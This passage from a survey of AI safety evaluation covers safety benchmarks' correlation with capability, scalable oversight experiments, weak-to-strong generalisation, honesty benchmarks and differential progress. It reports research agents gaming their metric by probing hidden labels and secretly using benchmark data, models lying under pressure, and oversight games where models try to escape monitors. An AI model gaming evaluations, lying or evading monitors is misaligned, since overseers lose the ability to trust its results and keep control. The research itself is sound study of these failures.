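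Other criticisms came in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarising the study. A commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models are often newer and may have had more safety training, so a correlation could reflect developers' past practices instead of what the benchmark measures. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could become positive. Someone could also artificially lower a correlation by choosing more models with extra safety training.

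Among the study's 27 base models, which have not been tuned for chat, the correlation with general capability was 90.5% for QuALITY, 80.4% for GPQA and 69.7% for TruthfulQA. Differences in later safety training cannot explain these figures, so the objection does not undermine the main finding about oversight and truthfulness benchmarks.

Resistance to human-written jailbreaks was lower in more capable models, with a correlation of −79.2% in base models and −31.4% in chat models. The correlation is probably stronger in base models because they have not learned to refuse, so the harm they do depends mostly on how well they can carry out a request. Chat training seems to weaken this link between capability and harm.

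In reply to shash42, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show a causal or permanent connection and said they make the most sense among models trained in similar ways. He defended them as a practical starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as models grow.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the use of correlation itself. If safety scores rose from 70.0 to 70.5 in exactly the order of the models' capability, the correlation would be 100%, but no company could advertise half a point as a breakthrough, and a safety method that added ten points would stand out. The commenter suggested also reporting how much the scores vary. adamk broadly agreed and said the team had focused on correlation to have a standard measure.

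### Will correlated problems solve themselves?

The post's title refers to Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that AI methods able to use more computing power eventually overtake those that cannot. adamk and colleagues apply this to safety, arguing that if a safety property improves as models grow, safety researchers should leave it to capability researchers and work on problems that will persist. They would ideally like to find training methods that make every safety property improve with capability, and do not regard the correlation itself as bad.

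This argument holds only if the benchmark measures the property people care about. TruthfulQA scores rose with capability, but Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found in *The MASK Benchmark* that models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest. Anyone who used TruthfulQA to decide whether honesty needed more research would have wrongly concluded that larger models would become honest without it.

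In the post, adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark may fail to capture its intended property and warn that correlations can change. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but the trend reversed as models grew further. They thought the same could happen with sycophancy. The 2024 correlations are therefore a better guide to the next generation of similar models than to much more capable ones.

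### Low correlation as a mark of quality

A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. Ren, Basart and colleagues state this limit, but a low correlation can still be treated as an endorsement. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses their data and calls a group of benchmarks "safetywashing-proof". Apart from three jailbreak tests, most of these benchmarks had very low correlations with one another. They may measure several distinct safety properties, or some may measure little of value, and the correlations alone don't show which is true.

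Noise makes the problem worse because it pulls correlations towards zero. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Without an estimate of the noise, a reader cannot tell whether a benchmark correlates weakly with capability because it measures something else or because it is unreliable. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, so even a precise score may count a minor lapse and a dangerous one equally.

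The researchers had helped create several of the benchmarks they assessed. ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, had a correlation of 97.9% with general capability and ETHICS had one of 82.2%, so they classed both as measures of capability. Their other benchmarks did better by the study's standard. MACHIAVELLI, WMDP and the jailbreak tests based on HarmBench had negative correlations. RuLES, which tests whether models follow simple rules, ranged from 41.6% for basic cases to 16.1% when users tried to make the model break the rules.

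The study's recommendation to prefer benchmarks with low or negative correlations with general capability therefore favours much of the group's own work. The Center for AI Safety listed both WMDP and the study among its research highlights for 2024. This overlap is a reason to want independent checks, but it is not evidence of bias. The group published its unfavourable results and released its code, so other researchers could repeat the analysis.

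### Holding the model fixed

A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still help test a safety method. Suppose researchers apply a method to one copy of a model and leave another copy unchanged. The copies are the same size and start with the same knowledge, so a difference in their TruthfulQA scores comes from the method. The method might still have raised the score by making the model more capable, but a separate capability test can check for that.

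Ren, Basart and colleagues reply that such norms have historically been weak. Early research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or damaged pictures used metrics that controlled for general capability, but later work drifted towards tests more closely correlated with it. They give a similar example from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, while others give enough information to answer. The second kind was meant as a comparison, not as a measure of bias. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety metric.

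The study therefore recommends benchmarks that control for capability in their design, as calibration error does, which is safer than relying on every later user to follow a rule. But it also mentions a norm that has lasted. Researchers who train models to recognise unfamiliar inputs commonly compare methods on the same model. A norm that sometimes fails can still be useful, because a paper's fixed-model comparison remains good evidence even if a company later misuses the benchmark.

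Their objection also applies mainly to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on. The post separates these from diagnostic benchmarks, which measure whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The designers of a diagnostic benchmark may expect its scores to correlate highly with general ability.

### What newer studies find

The main analysis covered only open models from 2024 or earlier. The broadest later study supports much of the original finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models, including closed ones, on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, excluded eight whose scores were unreliable or barely separated the models, and compared how the rest ranked the models.

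Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. Tests of refusing harmful requests and of avoiding needless refusals were exceptions. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and capability did not explain the difference. The patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

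Some correlations between benchmarks came from the format of the test. Benchmarks scored by a language model tended to correlate with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. In a joint analysis, sharing a format predicted correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. A safety test might therefore appear distinct from capability partly because a model grades it, while most capability tests are multiple choice.

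Results for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, are less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its standard score, F1, had a correlation of 76% with MMLU, but the proportion of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 16%. The same answers can therefore make R-Judge look closely tied to capability or almost independent of it, depending on which score is used. F1 is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

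Their study also shows that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −64%. The correlation was 2% when the study used 18 models. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50% in either direction.

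Safety benchmarks for AI agents may not measure a common property that capability could predict. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four such benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly for safety. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

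Several newer benchmarks report how their safety scores relate to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures whether agents tend to use dangerous capabilities. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents that operate computers stay safe during long tasks, and *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) examines how models respond to people in situations involving human rights. Their results, with those of Wang and colleagues, point in different directions:

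| Source | Safety measure | Capability measure | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PropensityBench* | Avoiding dangerous capabilities | Chatbot Arena rating | 10% |
| *LPS-Bench* | Safe conduct in long computer tasks | Following instructions | Positive |
| *HEARSAYBENCH* | Avoiding physical and social harm | The benchmark's own capability score | Little or none within two model families |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | MMLU and GPQA | −44% with 21 models, −16% with 40 |
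| Wang and colleagues | Resisting jailbreaks | MMLU and GPQA | 8% with 21 models, 34% with 41 |

*LPS-Bench* is the clearest case of agents becoming safer as they become more capable. It excludes tasks that an agent failed to carry out, so less capable models do not look safe just because they failed. But it also found that capability alone was not enough to make agents safe, since those running on open models still acted on unchecked assumptions and took unsafe steps along the way.

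*HEARSAYBENCH* covers more recent models and compares some from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on average safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both capability (by 0.61) and safety (by 0.11). These are only a few pairs of models, but they avoid some of the differences between developers that complicate larger comparisons.

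Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison within each of six organisations that had at least four models. The correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged −14% for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 26% for resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on who made them. This fits the criticism that a correlation across all models partly reflects developers' choices. The averages are uncertain, though, because each organisation contributed few models.

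### Whether developers report the correlation

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues recommended reporting the capabilities correlation of every new safety evaluation. The newer benchmarks have followed this recommendation only loosely. *The MASK Benchmark*, which shares several researchers with the 2024 study, compares honesty with training compute. *PropensityBench* measures capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, which the 2024 study counted as an alignment benchmark. Others use a single skill or a score of their own. Readers can see whether safety rose with some measure of ability, but because the measures differ, they cannot rank the benchmarks by how closely they track capability.

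Evidence about AI companies is scarcer, but it suggests that the older practices continue. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score is often the only measure of bias reported in recent commercial model releases. In their own data, this score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not say. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it failed to detect that the information is missing. Reducing either kind of error raises the score, so a company that reports only the score has not shown that its new model is less biased.

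## Testing whether an oversight method does more than raise accuracy

Testing an oversight method takes a different kind of experiment from benchmarking a model, because the method is a way of supervising models. The usual design is sandwiching, in which a supervisor who knows less than the system uses the method to look for an answer that experts already have. The researchers hide that answer from the supervisor and must also measure how well the supervisor does alone.

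Suppose a lawyer with no medical training must repeatedly decide which of two statements about an operation is true, with help from an AI system that knows more about surgery. Surgeons have already agreed on the correct answers. If the lawyer is right 70% of the time, the AI may have helped a lot or not at all, depending on how often the lawyer would have been right without it.

Researchers can create the gap in ability by choosing a weaker model as the supervisor, by giving the AI a text that the supervisor cannot see, or by letting only the AI use a tool such as a calculator. This choice affects what the result means. As in the early debate experiments, a supervisor who lacks the text may become more accurate just because the AI quotes from it.

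### The reward for telling the truth

Most experiments on judged debate report how accurate the judge is after the debate. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that this is the wrong measure. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on some grade-school mathematics problems, it argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore also be right more than 90% of the time, despite never checking the AI's answers.

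They propose measuring the agent score difference, which is how much better the AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenters run each question twice, assigning the AI the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI defended:

agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false

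The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A difference of zero means that the AI gains nothing by being truthful, and a negative difference means that it does better by lying.

To see how this can differ from accuracy, compare OpenTrust with a method in which the judge questions the AI and ends up accepting 95% of true answers and 55% of false ones. If the AI defends the truth 90% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time under either method, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The methods differ if the AI behaves in any other way:

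| | OpenTrust | Questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy if the AI defends the truth 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's accuracy if it does so 50% of the time | 50% | 70% |
| Judge's accuracy if it always lies | 0% | 45% |
| Agent score difference, using the acceptance rates as probabilities | 0 | 0.55 |

An AI trained to win the judge's agreement has no incentive to tell the truth under OpenTrust, but under questioning it wins far more often when it tells the truth. The equal accuracy in the first row depends on the AI's current honesty, which further training could change.

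Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and Claude and DeepSeek models as the agents. They replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which gives a scale from −2 to 2:

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument from the AI, with no questions | 1.23 |
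| Consultancy, in which the judge can question the AI (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate gave truth an advantage about one point larger than consultancy did, but less than 0.2 points larger than the judge's unaided opinion did. Many earlier experiments compared debate with consultancy, which by this measure is much worse than giving the judge no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking with the AI made the judge easier to manipulate. A debate experiment that doesn't also test the judge alone can make debate look far more useful than it is.

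In debate, the advantage of arguing for the truth also tended to grow as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging for the supervision claim. But the experiment was small, and the models lied only because the researchers told them to. The results apply to a model with its own reasons to deceive only if current models can imitate such a model reasonably well.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

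Another group of experiments trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI designed them as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). If the strong model only learned to copy the weaker model, it would copy its mistakes too. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the strong model does better than the weaker model it learned from.

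The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and used its predictions as labels for new examples. They trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do. The performance gap recovered is

(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6, of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The ratio can exaggerate small effects. If the teacher scores 78% and the copy 80%, a gain of one percentage point counts as half the gap.

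Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher, the largest student recovered only about 25%, but nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers and more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. In predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10%.

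The preference task is the closest of the three to alignment, because RLHF depends on a reward model that predicts preferences. The method also had its worst results on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on systems more capable than people, which is a useful safety finding even though the method did not solve the problem.

### Oversight or elicitation?

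Burns and colleagues say that when a student model outperforms its teacher, the teacher is not meant to supply the extra ability. They hope that weak labels will "elicit what the strong model already knows", as when a model that can write complicated code also knows whether the code does what the user wanted. Their largest models could already do many of the language tasks nearly as well after seeing five examples as after full training, so much of the knowledge was easy to elicit.

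*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that this explanation works in a simplified setting. In the paper's model, a small neural network has learned from earlier training roughly where the feature needed for a task lies, but not the feature itself. Training with scores from a weaker specialist is enough for the network to learn the feature and keep its other abilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can destroy features similar to the one being learned. The proof assumes that the network has useful prior knowledge, so it explains how elicitation could work but doesn't show that this happens in large language models.

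Weak-to-strong generalization does not require a language model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies it in ordinary linear regression, with a teacher and student of the same type. Neither has goals to align, so when the student outperforms its teacher, the result is evidence about learning from imperfect labels, not about oversight.

Elicitation can still be useful for safety. If a model knows that a program contains a hidden flaw but has learned to say what its reviewers would say, the reviewers need a way to get it to report what it knows. But the same technique would also make a model better at chess puzzles, so a high value supports a safety claim only if the task concerns safety, such as detecting dangerous code, and the student's remaining mistakes are not the dangerous ones.

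Two differences between the experiments and the real problem could make the results too optimistic. Language models learn from text written by people, so they have already seen people express the human-level knowledge that the experiments try to bring out. Knowledge beyond that of any person may be harder to bring out. Future models may also be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, which would make them more likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of copying, since students often became less accurate as training went on. Stopping training at the best moment recovered 15 more percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

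Later work has narrowed the gap, but these concerns remain. *Trust Functions* (2026), which trains a student to judge when its teacher is reliable, notes that weakly supervised models have generally still performed worse than models trained on correct answers. Errors do the most damage when the new examples differ from those the teacher learned from, which is likely when supervising a system on work that nobody has done before.

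### AI agents work on the problem

AI agents can try to raise the performance gap recovered, because it is a single number that a computer can calculate. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

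The agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, and some exploited this. They tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. They also worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a separate programming task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student's knowledge. A high performance gap recovered can therefore come from shortcuts that involve neither oversight nor elicitation.

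Tests on new data are better evidence. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could be due to chance. They tried only one way of drawing out the larger model's preferences and think a better one might have worked. So far, the agents have solved a well-defined version of the problem, but they haven't shown that the solution carries over to the models that companies release.

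Agents can also work on safety properties directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and also worked in new situations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat proposals from 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. These results support a safety claim more directly than recovering a performance gap does, because the agents reduced the harmful behaviour itself. But some agents again tried to cheat, for instance by secretly using benchmark data in a method that an automated reviewer then approved.

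Such cheating raises the question of how people could supervise AI research they do not fully understand. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes testing whether they can by using research problems that experts have already solved, but too recently for the solutions to be in the agents' training data. Non-experts would work on the problems with the agents' help, and the researchers would check whether the non-experts reached the known result. This is the same design as the lawyer's question about surgery, but with a whole research project instead of a single question.

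### How oversight changes with the gap

A method that works when the supervisor is slightly weaker than the system may fail when the gap is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the gap between two ratings predicts the chance of winning:

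P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings.

The four games responded differently to general ability:

- In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.
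- In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a killer among them, both roles improved with ability, but the villagers improved faster.
- In a programming game, one model hid a flaw in some code and another looked for it. Ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because better models more often wrote flaws that worked, not because their flaws were harder to spot.
- In a role-played story about an AI trying to escape from a company, more capable monitors did better and more capable escapers did not.

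Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next, and so on. Adding stages makes each step easier, but it also adds a chance of failure because every stage has to succeed. For a final system 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, the estimated success rates with the best number of stages were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the programming game and 9.4% in the escape story. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

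These estimates come from simple games, and a model pretending to escape may behave differently from one that is trying to. The study is useful mainly because it lets researchers measure how large a gap a supervision method tolerates and how often it fails, instead of only reporting that the method helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the debate result may also have arisen simply because better judges knew more of the answers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, on which more capable models score higher anyway, and they did not get harder as the judges improved. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to make the questions harder as the judges improve, or subtract the score each judge gets alone.

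### When help misleads the supervisor

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with people. They chose questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so that few participants would know the answers. They told participants in the second experiment that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its answers were right 75% of the time in both experiments.

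In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The method did better than people working alone but worse than accepting all of the AI's answers, which would have scored 75%. Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the discussion. This made no clear difference overall, though it seemed to help when the AI was wrong.

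The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, generated by GPT-4, to investigate when checking its answer.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer and web research | 74% |
| The same, with the AI's research suggestions | 73% |
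| Web research without any AI (10 people) | 73% |

The suggestions did not help. Among the first 67 participants, people who received them did slightly worse than the others, although the difference disappeared in a second wave with different instructions and a bonus for correct answers. This may be partly because of the quality of the suggestions, since experts thought only about 40% were likely to be useful. The group without AI was small, but its two best members did better than all 106 people in the main experiment.

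Web research also made people more confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer contains many true statements, and a person who verifies several of them may come to trust the false conclusion too. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a similar result from a fact-checking experiment, in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

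In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants answered themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the chatbot. This strategy works only while people can answer questions that the model cannot, so it should become less useful as models improve.

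Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare oversight methods with "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. They knew of no published experiment in which a method had beaten this baseline with human judges and a leading model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distrust the baseline because it rewards a judge for trusting models that happen to be truthful today. Each group is right about a different claim. Comparing a method with open consultancy shows whether it is worth using with current models, while measuring the agent score difference shows whether training with it would encourage honesty. A method could fail the first test and pass the second, which would justify studying it further but not yet relying on it.

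### Comparing a statement with a belief

All of these experiments count how often the supervisor or the student reaches the right answer. To find out whether a method makes a model more honest, researchers also have to know what the model believed when it spoke. *The MASK Benchmark*, in which Ren and colleagues pressed models to misstate facts, keeps three things apart: the truth, the answer a model gives when it has no reason to lie, and the answer it gives under pressure. Most truthfulness benchmarks measure accuracy, because they compare a model's beliefs with the truth. Checking its answers under pressure against the truth would not measure honesty either, since that can misclassify a model in both directions:

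| Belief | Statement under pressure | Statement checked against the truth | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pass | Honest |
| Right | Wrong | Fail | Lie |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Fail | Honest |
| Wrong | Right | Pass | Lie |

The prompts must change what the model has reason to say without changing what it believes. Ren and colleagues therefore avoided prompts that claimed there was new evidence, and for yes-or-no facts they asked two extra indirect questions to confirm the belief. Another language model sorted the answers. Its results matched those of human reviewers in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases, so small differences between models may not mean much.

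Measuring honesty separately from accuracy let the researchers find that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. They think the more honest models scored higher because of choices their developers made, especially in fine-tuning. Honesty can also diverge from other safety properties. DeepSeek-R1 gave more unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3 in DeepSeek's own tests, but it lied less often under pressure (42.9% against 53.5%).

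To test an oversight method, a researcher could train one copy of a model with the method and another without it, then run both on the benchmark. If only accuracy improves, the method has taught the model more facts. If lying falls while accuracy stays the same, the method has changed what the model does with the facts it has. Ren and colleagues achieved some improvement of the second kind by adjusting models' internal activity.

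The test has two weaknesses that matter for this comparison. The honesty score counts every answer that is not a lie as honest, so a method that taught a model to dodge questions would appear to make it more honest. The test also relies on the model to reveal its belief when there is no obvious pressure, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would be counted as honest but mistaken.

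### Severe tests

Navaie argues that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture and try to refute it, instead of summarising how often a system behaved well. The idea comes from the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that, in Mayo's version, a claim gains credibility by passing a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have found a flaw if there had been one.

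Simple arithmetic shows how weak a good average can be. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one case out of 1,000. If p is the failure rate and n the number of independent tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails in one of every 1,000 cases on average, 100 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing a failure, so the model will probably get a perfect score. With 1,000 tests the chance is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends doing this kind of calculation before an evaluation, so that a company knows which claims the results could support. It compares current practice to early drug approvals, which treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. It also borrows from medicine the requirement that a substitute measure must predict the outcome people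 care about. Results on grade-school mathematics may not predict how well a method supervises advanced research, however many problems the experimenters use.

An oversight method can also score well on average while rewarding a lie on some questions. Suppose a method is tested on 100 questions. On 99 of them, the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false. On the last, the judge gives the true answer 0.2 and the false one 0.9. The average agent score difference is 1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2, higher than that of any method in the 2025 experiment. But the AI does better by lying on the last question, and if trained for reward, it would tend to learn to tell that lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later studies examine the worst score differences as well as the average, because a single flawed piece of code could be enough for a capable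 system to escape its developers' control.

For some tasks, an overseer can limit the damage from every strategy the AI might use, including ones nobody has tried. Zhang and colleagues study a person who checks an AI's claim by examining small parts of it. If the AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, the person doesn't have to redo the multiplication by hand, which would be slow and error-prone, because a quick random check catches a wrong result at least half the time. If the person makes no mistakes, a wrong result passes five such checks at most once in 32 attempts, whatever strategy the AI uses. But more checks also make the person more likely to reject a correct result. If the person wrongly fails 2% of the checks on a correct result, it passes all five only 90% of the time.

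The guarantee requires knowing the chance that each check will expose a false claim. Researchers can calculate that chance for multiplication or for a conference timetable with fixed rules, but not for most of the work people want AI systems to do, such as giving honest advice or designing an experiment. When Zhang and colleagues simulated the process on difficult science questions, with a second language model in place of the person, the answers that passed were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the chance can't be calculated, researchers have to search for failures directly, and if they find none, the method deserves credit only in proportion to how hard they searched.

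## When a gain in both still favours safety

Many methods in this field make models both safer and more capable. Researchers judge such a method by whether it makes differential progress, meaning that it improves safety more than the capabilities that create risk. A capability externality is a gain in general capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Researchers disagree about how to measure the gains in safety and capability, and about how large an externality they should accept.

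### From dangerous technologies to AI research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002. He thought that people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.

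It is often hard to say which technologies are worth promoting. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom's paper named superintelligence as one, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. A missile shield, though apparently defensive, may make a country more willing to strike first. Nielsen concludes that several independent evaluators should regularly reassess whether a line of work reduces risk, particularly now that funders use differential technological development to choose projects.

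Hendrycks and Woodside applied the idea to individual AI research methods in 2022. They wanted researchers who claim differential progress to show it with measurements rather than rely on intuition.

### The trend test

Hendrycks and Woodside compared image classifiers on their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and on how well they detected anomalies, meaning inputs unlike those they had learned from. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, so a team could report progress on this safety measure just by building a more accurate classifier. Hendrycks and Woodside do not count that as differential progress, because the new classifier only follows the existing trend. A method makes differential progress if it raises the safety score above what the trend predicts for a model of that capability.

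They also used the trend to show why such methods are necessary. If the trend continued, a classifier with perfect accuracy would still have an anomaly detection score of only about 88%, so more accurate classifiers alone would not solve the problem.

If the trend is a straight line, the calculation is

differential gain = change in safety − (slope × change in capability)

Suppose that safety scores usually rise by 10 points for each unit of capability. A method that adds one unit of capability and 12 points of safety has a differential gain of 12 − 10, or 2 points. Other changes to the same model would give different results:

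| Change to the model | Capability | Safety | Predicted by the trend | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model | +1 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Use the method in the example | +1 | +12 | +10 | +2 |
| Use a narrow safety method | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Weaken the model | −1 | −5 | −10 | +5 |

The last row has the highest differential gain, but the model has become less safe. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that reducing capability is unlikely to help in practice, since developers may not use a method that reduces it. A sensible test should therefore also require safety to rise in absolute terms.

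The two middle rows have the same differential gain, but only one of the methods makes the model more capable. The calculation cannot show whether 2 extra points of safety are worth an extra unit of capability. That depends on what a more capable model could do, who would have access to it and how soon someone else would have built one.

The result is also sensitive to the slope. If the true slope is 13 points instead of 10, the method in the example falls one point short of the trend. Slopes estimated from a few dozen models are imprecise, so a small differential gain may result from error in the trend line. Testing the method on a fixed model avoids part of this problem, but researchers still need the trend to judge how much of the safety gain came with the added capability.

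### What would have happened anyway

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, lead author on the 2025 study that proposed the agent score difference, argues that the usual comparison ignores what would have happened without the research. Many people work on capabilities, so someone else would probably have made a similar advance soon. Fewer people work on safety, so a safety advance may be harder to replace. On this view, a project that contributes equally to both can still be valuable.

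In the example above, if the method had not been published, another team might have found the same capability gain six months later, along with the usual 10 points of safety, while nobody would have found the other 2 points for five years. In that case, publishing the method brings one unit of capability and 10 points of safety forward by six months, and 2 points of safety forward by five years. Looking only at the totals would lead a reader to overestimate both the harm and most of the benefit.

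The objection is correct, but it does not favour every project. Companies would probably also have developed a safety method themselves if they wanted it for their products. Some capability advances are hard to replace, too. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that unusual research rarely brings advanced AI closer but could do so by a lot when it does, because nobody else was about to have the same idea. Mainstream research is more likely to bring it closer, but by less.

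Pallavi Sudhir also worries that the emphasis on differential progress rewards harmless but useless work. A serious solution to alignment may require researchers to imagine more powerful systems and learn something general about intelligence, which could help people build those systems. One reader with a background in how the human mind works had run into this problem. Each of the reader's alignment plans was designed for a particular kind of advanced AI and sounded vague without a description of how to build that AI. Publishing the description might speed up the development of dangerous systems, so the reader discussed the plans with only a handful of people and made slow progress.

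### Research that needs time in sequence

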